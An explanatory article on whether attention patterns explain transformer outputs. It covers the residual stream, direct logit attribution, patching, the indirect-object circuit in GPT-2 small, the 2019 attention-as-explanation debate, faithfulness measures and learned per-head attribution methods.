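# When attention patterns explain a transformer's output, and how to find the steps they miss

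## How a transformer produces an output: attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost every current language model is a transformer. Its characteristic operation is attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head divides its attention among that position and all earlier ones. The shares are called attention weights, and they are easy to read off and plot. The table of these weights for all positions is the head's attention pattern, and each of its rows sums to 1.

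People often use attention patterns to explain an output, saying for example that the model answered "Mary" because it attended to "Mary". This explanation claims that something in the network caused a head to attend there, that the head moved information about "Mary" from that position, that this information raised the score of the answer, and that the rest of the network contributed less to the answer than the head did. The pattern shows only where the head attended. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) likewise say that attention indicates where information may flow, but not what the information is, how the network transforms it or whether the prediction needs it. Checking those further claims requires some knowledge of what happens between prompt and answer.

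### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model arrives at that word, and researchers were still using the task as a testbed in 2026.

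The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each position has from the first layer to the last. It is hundreds of numbers long in a small model and can run to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer then adds to it twice. The attention heads go first: each takes in the residual vectors of the current and earlier positions and adds a vector of its own at the current one. After them comes the MLP, a feed-forward block that takes in the updated vector at a single position and adds another. In symbols, with $o_i^h$ for the output of head $h$ at position $i$:

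$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h o_i^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i')$$

Inside the MLP, one matrix expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix shrinks the list back to the original length. The numbers after the nonlinear step are the MLP's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the MLP's output as a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each scaled by how active its neuron is. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but they never combine information from different positions. The model has to produce its answer at the final "to", and only attention can bring information about "Mary" there. This is a large part of why it is tempting to look to attention for explanations.

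After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result is one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To study the choice between two answers, researchers subtract one logit from the other. The logit difference (or margin) between "Mary" and "John" equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 2 means that "Mary" is about seven times as probable as "John".

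Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1 for the right name over the other. The right name scored higher on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49% because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so those other words don't affect it. The model's accuracy on the task depends on what counts as success, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts it at about 80%.

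### One attention head

A head computes its output in three steps. Let $i$ be the position where the head writes and $j$ any position up to and including $i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query of position $i$, and $x_j W_K$ is the key of position $j$. Their dot product, divided by the square root of their dimension $d_h$ (often 64 or 128), gives a score. The softmax turns the scores for each query position into positive attention weights that sum to 1. With two positions and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head has to place all its weight somewhere, even when some of it serves no purpose on a given prompt. Each source position also has a value vector, $x_j W_V$. The head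 averages these vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream.

(The $x$ in these formulas is a normalised copy of the residual vector. Before each block, GPT-2 subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, an operation known as LayerNorm. Many newer models only divide by the root mean square.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that a head's four matrices act only in pairs. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from the tokens it attends to. The two circuits are separate functions with separate parameters. If two positions give the same attention weight to the same earlier token, the head writes the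 same thing from that token into both, regardless of the scores that produced the weight.

We can use the separation by running a model once, recording all its attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, so we can calculate exactly how much each token contributes to them. Ordinary models lack this linearity because every MLP has a nonlinear step. In models with more than one layer, the inputs to later heads also mix information from several tokens. For example, the $x_j$ that a head in layer 9 receives from the position of "Mary" is the embedding of "Mary" plus everything the earlier layers added, some of which came from other positions.

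Newer architectures change the inside of these blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the common variants, including grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many MLPs. The blocks still add their outputs to a residual stream, so the accounting below still applies.

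### The output as a sum

Since every component only adds to the residual stream, the final vector at the last position $n$ is a plain sum of the embedding, all head outputs and all MLP outputs:

$$x_n^{\text{final}} = x_n^{0} + \sum_{\ell,h} o_n^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m_n^{\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ runs over layers and $m_n^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. Excluding constant biases, GPT-2 small has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

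Now let $u$ be the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John", and let $\sigma$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides. (The rest of the normalisation is linear, and one can fold it into $u$.) Then

$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_n^{0}\cdot u + \sum_{\ell,h} o_n^{\ell,h}\cdot u + \sum_{\ell} m_n^{\ell}\cdot u\Big)$$

Each term is the direct contribution of one component, which is the part of the logit difference that the component writes itself, without passing through later components. Researchers usually call this method direct logit attribution. In practice, the contributions add up to nearly the right total. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), their sum is within 0.04 of the exact margin of 4.31. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied models of three to four billion parameters and matched the answer logit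 to within 0.05 on every prompt.

The direct contributions add up correctly when $\sigma$ is treated as fixed, but $\sigma$ depends on the whole final vector, so removing one component also rescales everything that remains. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this effect in GPT-2 small. For every head, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they computed the direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the scale held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final vector, let the scale adjust, and recorded how much the logit changed. The two numbers differed by an average of 49% of the typical effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The discrepancy was exactly zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, so the normalisation accounts for all of it.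 The error is probably smaller for a difference between two logits, because whatever the two tokens have in common cancels, but it does not vanish. A direct contribution is therefore a component's correct share of the total for the run that took place, but only a rough guide to what the total would be without that component.

A head's contribution splits further, by source position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this finer split to study how models recall facts. Through a single head, position $j$ contributes

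$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\; a_{nj}\,\big(x_j W_V W_O \cdot u\big)$$

In each attention-head term, the attention weight is multiplied by the effect that the attended position would have per unit of weight, which can be large or small, positive or negative. Suppose that a head puts weights of 0.88 and 0.12 on two positions, and that per unit of weight they would add 0.5 and −4 to the logit difference. Their contributions are then 0.44 and −0.48, so the position with less attention has the slightly larger effect, and it works against the answer. The MLP terms and the embedding term contain no attention weight, although an MLP may be transforming something that a head brought in earlier.

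The sum attributes each contribution only to the last component that wrote it. Suppose an early head writes a signal that causes a later head to attend to "Mary". The sum then attributes the answer to the later head, and the early head may show a direct contribution near zero even if the answer would change without it. Gao and Gao therefore treat the sum as an accounting identity and use interventions to find where a contribution originated.

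### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average over a set of prompts, or its value from another prompt. The resulting change in the logit difference shows how much the answer depended on that component. Wang and colleagues used averages because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average as a constant offset.

Patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists the names causal tracing and interchange intervention for it. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of copying an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

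### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Completing the sentence about Mary and John is called indirect object identification. John is the subject, Mary is the indirect object, and the model has to output her name. A simple way to do this is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find the heads that carry out this procedure. They used path patching, which limits the effect of the copied activation to chosen routes through the network, and took the replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names. They identified 26 heads in seven classes. They number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

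Duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0 are the clearest) attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) supply a similar signal by attending from the second "John" to the token just after the first, which previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have marked as following that name. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for subject) attend from the final "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and move the signal to the last position. There it enters the queries of the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and shifts their attention away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy that name to the output. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but lower those names' logits, which reduces the logit difference.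 Eight backup name movers do little of the copying in a normal run but take it over when an experimenter ablates the name movers.

A plot of head 9.9 alone would show heavy attention from "to" to "Mary", but not the steps that rule out "John". Those steps happen in earlier layers, partly at another position, and they affect head 9.9 only through its query.

Wang and colleagues had evidence of the copying that does not depend on the attention pattern. They took the residual vector at a name after the first MLP, passed it through a name mover's OV circuit and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they flipped the sign of the OV matrix and got 98%. Later work also called head 10.7 a copy-suppression head,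 and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses that name.

Results from a rerun in *MURANO* (2026), which presents a toolkit for such experiments, mostly agree with this account. Replacing head outputs at the last token with outputs from a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference most for the three name movers and raised it most for the two negative name movers. Average attention to the correct name was 0.81 for head 9.9, 0.74 for 9.6 and 0.46 for 10.0. Results for the S-inhibition step were mixed. Patching the name movers' queries through the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 29% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts for head 9.9 and by 23% for 10.0, but raised it by 5% for 9.6.

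## What it means to explain an output by attention: the debate of 2019 and after

The sentence "the model answered Y because it attended to X" combines five claims, and the explanation is correct only if all five are true. They form links in a chain:

1. The attention weight on X's position reflects how much the head passed on from there.
2. The position still stands for its word, so what the head read there was about X.
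3. What the head passed on changed the output in favour of Y.
4. The head attended to X for the reason given.
5. No further step does the work credited to the head.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A head may place a weight of 0.9 on a position whose value vector is close to zero, so that most of what it writes comes from other positions. The circuit for the sentence about Mary and John has examples of three other failures. The S-inhibition heads move a signal from the second "John" that the name is a repeat. Head 10.7 lowers the scores of the names it attends to. Head 9.9 attends to "Mary", but not because she is the likely recipient of a drink. Finally, a head may correctly bring the name of a landmark to the last position while an MLP there supplies the city.

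The debate that started in 2019 was mostly about two of these links: whether attended positions represent the words at those positions, and whether the weights affect the output. It began with networks much simpler than GPT-2.

### The networks in the first experiments

Before the transformer existed, researchers first added attention to recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time while carrying a running state. It became common to print the attention weights as a heatmap over the words and treat the darkest words as the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*.

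Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one hidden state $h_t$ per token. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The model uses one set of weights $\alpha_t$ for the whole text, and the final layer receives only the weighted average. Only a simple output layer comes after the attention, so any step the explanation leaves out must be in the BiLSTM.

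Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven two-way classification tasks (with texts including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries), on question answering, and on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length ranged from 8 to almost 2,200 tokens. They argued that if attention explains predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

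### Agreement with other measures of importance

For each word, they computed two alternative scores. The gradient score is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the ranking from each score with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

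The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. Between attention and leave-one-out scores, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On IMDB film reviews, the average for gradients was 0.37, which means that attention and gradients ranked roughly two in three pairs in the same order, compared with one in two expected by chance.

In a second kind of model, Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. Agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The attention mechanism was the same, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the BiLSTM, which lets each hidden state absorb information from the rest of the text. A weight on the hidden state at "waste" therefore also applies to information from other words.

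Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradient and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth about a model either, so it is unclear how much weak agreement with them should count against attention. They also granted that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary order lowers τ. They replied that on nearly every dataset the gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with attention, although the same noise affects both comparisons. This is a fair answer to the worry about noise, but it doesn't settle whether agreement is the right test. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) review the later debate in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* and report Neely and colleagues' conclusion that agreement between explanation methods should not count as evidence unless a ground truth is available.

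### Different weights, same output

The better-known experiments changed the attention weights. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even though one word had held a large share of the attention.

For each text, they then searched for adversarial weights, a set as different as possible from the original that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model had attended mainly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01, and randomly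 shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, different weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the discharge summary reveal the diagnosis. In the other tasks, different weights barely changed the output, which follows if many hidden states would each support nearly the same prediction on their own. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found this in models of this type in *Staying True to Your Word*.

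Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this second set of experiments on two grounds. First, the trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any actual model would attend in that way. Second, one explanation does not rule out another. The average review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings produce the same output.

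Whether this second objection succeeds depends on what "because" means. If the claim is only that the average drew mostly on the position of "waste" in this run, the adversarial weights do not refute it, since they show only that a different average would have produced the same output. But people usually also want to know that the model would have answered differently if it had not attended to "waste", and for that review it would have given the same answer. The experiment refutes this counterfactual claim even though no trained model would produce the adversarial weights, because the claim is about what happens when only the attention changes.

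### Four tests of whether the weights matter

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests, on the two-way classification tasks only. They first trained models in which every token receives the same weight. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, by at most 0.008. They dropped both datasets because attention cannot explain much in a model that performs about as well without it. Some of the earlier evidence against attention had therefore come from tasks where learned attention weights barely improved performance.

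Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset) but a lot on texts about patients without diabetes, which makes the very different adversarial weights on those texts less impressive.

The third test used frozen attention weights from the trained BiLSTM to guide a much simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model.

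The last test was a fairer adversary. Instead of picking weights text by text, they trained a complete model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the two predictions, the second is the distance between the two sets of attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a model whose F1 was within 0.01 of the original's and whose attention differed from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. For most datasets, though, changing the attention changed the predictions considerably more than the text-by-text search had suggested.

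They also used weights from trained adversaries to guide the simple classifier. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Isolated words, equal weights | Isolated words, BiLSTM's weights | Isolated words, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
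| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier on every dataset, even more than weights it learned for itself. The adversary's weights did harm on SST and IMDB, and on Diabetes they helped far less than the originals. (The adversaries used here had a stronger push to attend differently than the best imitators. On Diabetes the adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690.)

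So the learned weights are not arbitrary, since they pick out words that carry information about the label. But this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words for a given prediction. A list of emotional adjectives would also help a simple classifier of film reviews, but it wouldn't explain what some other network computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves wrote that the adversaries they had found should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation in attention.

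### Erasing items until the decision changes

Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention an easier standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They asked only whether a weight indicates how much the hidden state at that position matters to the layer that receives it, not whether it indicates anything about the original word. To test this, they set an item's weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurs in training.

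Their models sorted documents into five or ten classes. Some had a single attention layer over all words, and others attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, erasing the most-attended sentence usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But the difference was often tiny, and in 84% to 90% of documents neither erasure changed the predicted class.

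That figure alone is weak evidence against attention as an explanation. If three sentences in a question are about sport, each can be enough to classify it, so erasing one doesn't change the predicted class even if the model used all three. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should change the class after few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking and with rankings by gradient (how strongly the decision responds to each attention weight) and by gradient times weight.

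The attention ranking often required fewer erasures to change the output than the random ranking, but often more than the gradient ranking. In every model with an encoder, documents where the gradient ranking required fewer erasures than attention outnumbered those where attention required fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In 10 of these 16 models, the gradient ranking required fewer erasures on more than half of all documents. Redundant evidence cannot explain this gap, because both rankings were tested on the same documents.

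The encoder mattered here too. With a recurrent encoder and attention over hundreds of words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the words had been removed. It changed much sooner when the encoder let each word see only its close neighbours. With no encoder, it changed sooner still, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. This matches what Jain and Wallace saw when they removed the BiLSTM. For anyone working on transformers, the most useful finding of the early debate is probably that attention is a better guide to which words matter when the positions have not yet exchanged information.

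Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. This is a milder claim than the title *Attention is not Explanation*, and it fits the results in both papers better.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was over what an explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction already in use. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

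Therefore, showing that a heatmap looks right to people or helps them cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning. They also warn against using the correct answers to score explanations, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should look wrong too.

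They traced the existing tests of faithfulness back to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The trained adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter relies on this.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg place the adversarial weights of Jain and Wallace here.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Heatmaps and erasure tests need this.

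None of these assumptions is true in general. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result, so a second model with the same outputs and different attention may work differently from the first. Contributions are not independent when either of two sentences would be enough on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg, who did not endorse the assumptions, argued that because every explanation simplifies, a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They argued that the field should instead measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

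DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, supplied two such measures, following earlier work by Yu and colleagues. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's prediction falls when the selected words are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words remain and, despite the name, should be low. Suppose the probability is 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the selected words, and 0.80 on the selected words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.10. If the selected words are enough on their own but removing them changes little, the text probably contains the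 same evidence twice. To score a ranking such as attention, DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

They applied the measures to attention, to gradients and to LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three on all seven datasets. For fact-checking claims (the FEVER dataset), it scored 0.037, against 0.034 for a random ranking and 0.212 for LIME. It did better on film reviews, scoring 0.129 against 0.058 for random and 0.187 for LIME. But on five of the seven datasets, attention's rankings best matched the passages that people had marked as evidence, so the more plausible ranking was often less faithful.

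These measures can also mislead, because a text with half its words missing is unlike the training data. Some of the drop in probability may therefore come from how unusual the text has become, rather than from the loss of those particular words. Comparing the result with random removal helps but does not fully solve the problem.

### What carries over to transformers

Most of the 2019 experiments used models with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network. GPT-2 small, by contrast, has 144 heads, and information can bypass any of them. Serrano and Smith said that they had not tested multi-head attention or self-attention. Even the ERASER models that contained a transformer (BERT) took their attention scores from an extra layer on top, not from BERT's own heads.

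The finding that changing attention weights barely matters transfers worst. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) showed in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that it depends on the task. When they trained recurrent models with equal weights, accuracy on single-text classification fell by about half a point on average. On the inference dataset SNLI, it fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, close to guessing among three answers. Performance dropped by about half on both paired-text tasks and translation.

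They explain the difference by where the query comes from. In the single-text classifiers, the query is a fixed vector, the same for every input, so the attention layer scales each hidden state up or down according to that state's own content. With two texts, the weights on one text depend on the other. A transformer head is more like the second case, because its query comes from the current position and changes with the context. So we should not expect a transformer to tolerate scrambled attention throughout. These results show that a model needs its attention, but not that the most-attended word is the reason for a particular answer.

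A single head is different because many other heads work alongside it. The point about alternative weights also holds in small transformers. Lopardo and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues on transformers that learn to match brackets, in which one layer's attention pattern could be almost random while accuracy stayed high. In a related study of how transformers learn topics, other parts of the network compensated for uniform attention.

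The problem of information mixing between positions applies fully to transformers, and may be worse in deep ones, where every layer mixes the information again. Tutek and Šnajder saw a hint of this when they stacked recurrent layers. Shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 on IMDB by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. They consider these results preliminary.

Attention weights in any architecture also don't show whether an item helped or hurt the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the most-attended item from an input and checked whether the model became less confident, as it should if that item supported the answer. The model instead became more confident in 28% of cases on news articles, 31% on Yelp reviews and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight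 by its gradient cut these rates to between 2% and 6%. The experiments on image questions included two transformers, so the problem is not limited to recurrent networks. Lopardo and colleagues reach a similar view from the mathematics of a one-layer transformer classifier, because the weight is only one factor in what a token contributes.

None of the 2019 experiments examined why the attention went where it did. They took the weights as given, or replaced them, and looked at what happened afterwards. The question hardly arose for a classifier with a fixed query, but in a transformer much of the computation may go into determining where to attend, as the steps that rule out "John" show. Recent language models also give reason for caution about the weights themselves. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a model told to avoid a particular word, and reports that average attention to that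 word in the instruction was 1.1% when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded.

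## How well attention weights predict what current models do

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used attention weights to predict which parts of the input a model's output depends on and whether that output is correct. The weights predict what an output depends on well if someone first measures how much each head should count, but they are much worse at predicting whether the output is correct.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

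Suppose a model has answered a question about a long document, and we want to know which passages it relied on for one sentence of the answer. We can test this directly by removing passages, rerunning the model and measuring how much less probable the sentence becomes, but this takes dozens of runs per sentence. Using the attention weights takes no extra runs, because the model already computed them when it answered. However, averaging them over all heads works well for some models and badly for others.

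Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, kept the heads separate and learned how much each one should count. Their method, AT2, divides the context into sources, which can be tokens, sentences or whole passages. It has five steps:

1. For each source and each head, add up the attention weights on the source's tokens, and average this sum over the tokens of the answer sentence.
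2. Pick about half of the sources at random, block all attention to them, and record the model's new probability for the same sentence. Do this 32 times.
3. Repeat both steps for 2,000 training examples.
4. Fit one coefficient per head, so that the weighted sums of attention track the recorded probabilities as closely as possible.
5. For any new answer, read off the attention weights and combine them using the stored coefficients, without blocking anything.

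If $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from step 1 for head $h$ of layer $\ell$ and source $s$, the score of a source and the predicted result of blocking are

$$w_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s), \qquad \hat f(v) = \sum_s v_s\, w_s$$

where $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient and $v_s$ is 1 if the source stays and 0 if it is blocked. Training maximises the correlation between $\hat f$ and the measured probabilities, after a logit transformation. It starts from equal coefficients, which amounts to averaging attention over heads.

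In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and wrote that a player had kicked field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 of layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Attention averaged over all heads was highest on a token that seemed arbitrary.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, where the sources included the model's own intermediate reasoning. The strongest alternative was a regression fitted separately to each answer, using 32 to 256 rounds of blocking sources. AT2 did roughly as well on two measures: how much the answer's probability fell without the five top-scoring sources, and how closely the predicted effects of random removals matched the real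 effects in rank order. It also beat gradients and averaged attention, and still did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients fitted to a general instruction dataset worked about as well as coefficients fitted to the task itself.

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. The separate regressions need at least 32 passes per answer for similar quality, so AT2 uses less compute overall after roughly 2,000 answers. Once trained, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute attention weights it did not store.

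The scores can also be used to choose which passages to give a model. On HotpotQA, a dataset where each question requires two passages mixed with irrelevant ones, the researchers kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when averaged attention or a 32-round regression chose the passages.

The main limitation that Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge is that attention weights capture only first-order effects, so a sum of separate scores cannot represent redundant evidence, such as two passages that state the same fact. They also note that attention helps produce the whole predicted distribution, not just the token the model outputs. For example, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to material relevant to both.

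Attention weights can also miss indirect influence. Blocking a source also stops other positions in the context from attending to it and passing on its content. AT2 uses only the attention weights from the answer to the source, so they reflect this indirect influence only where it coincides with direct attention.

### Extending the method to images

A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into one or more tokens, which the text tokens can attend to. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to four vision-language models that write out long chains of reasoning. They used a separate vision model to group the patches into regions, then blocked random sets of regions. They fitted one coefficient per attention head to predict how much blocking a set would lower the probability of a reasoning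 step. Training used 2,000 examples and took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the averages over five kinds of task were:

| Method | Rank correlation with measured effects | Drop in log-probability without the top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Attention averaged over heads | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
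| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP (propagates relevance back through the layers) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The other three models gave similar figures. Random scores probably reach 0.31 instead of 0 because they are all positive, so their sum is higher when more regions stay visible, and the probability of the text is higher then too. If so, averaged attention adds only a little information beyond the number of blocked regions. The same attention weights predict far better with learned coefficients.

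The coefficients transferred less well than in AT2. When Kang and colleagues trained on one kind of task and tested on another, the correlation fell from between 0.70 and 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.65, although training on a mixture restored it. They also fitted the coefficients only to examples that the model answered correctly. On reasoning that led to a wrong answer, the predictions became less accurate about a fifth of the way through. This weakness matters because people often want an explanation precisely when a model has gone wrong. Kang and colleagues also found that the important regions shift more in failed reasoning, but some of that movement may be error in the scores.

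### Attention to the right place in wrong answers

If attention to the relevant evidence reliably led to correct answers, models should attend to the wrong place when they answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several model families, including LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma, using images in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each question. It averaged the attention weights over the heads in each layer, then compared patches inside and outside the boxes, separately for right and wrong answers.

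Early layers attended mostly to the text of the question. Deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. When patches were ranked by attention from only the 10% of layers that located evidence best, a randomly chosen evidence patch ranked above a randomly chosen other patch 79% to 85% of the time across six models, counting both right and wrong answers.

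Liu and colleagues concluded that the models often detect the evidence but fail to use it. To help the models use it, the researchers darkened the parts of the image that had received little attention and asked the question again. Exact-match accuracy rose by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points across eight models.

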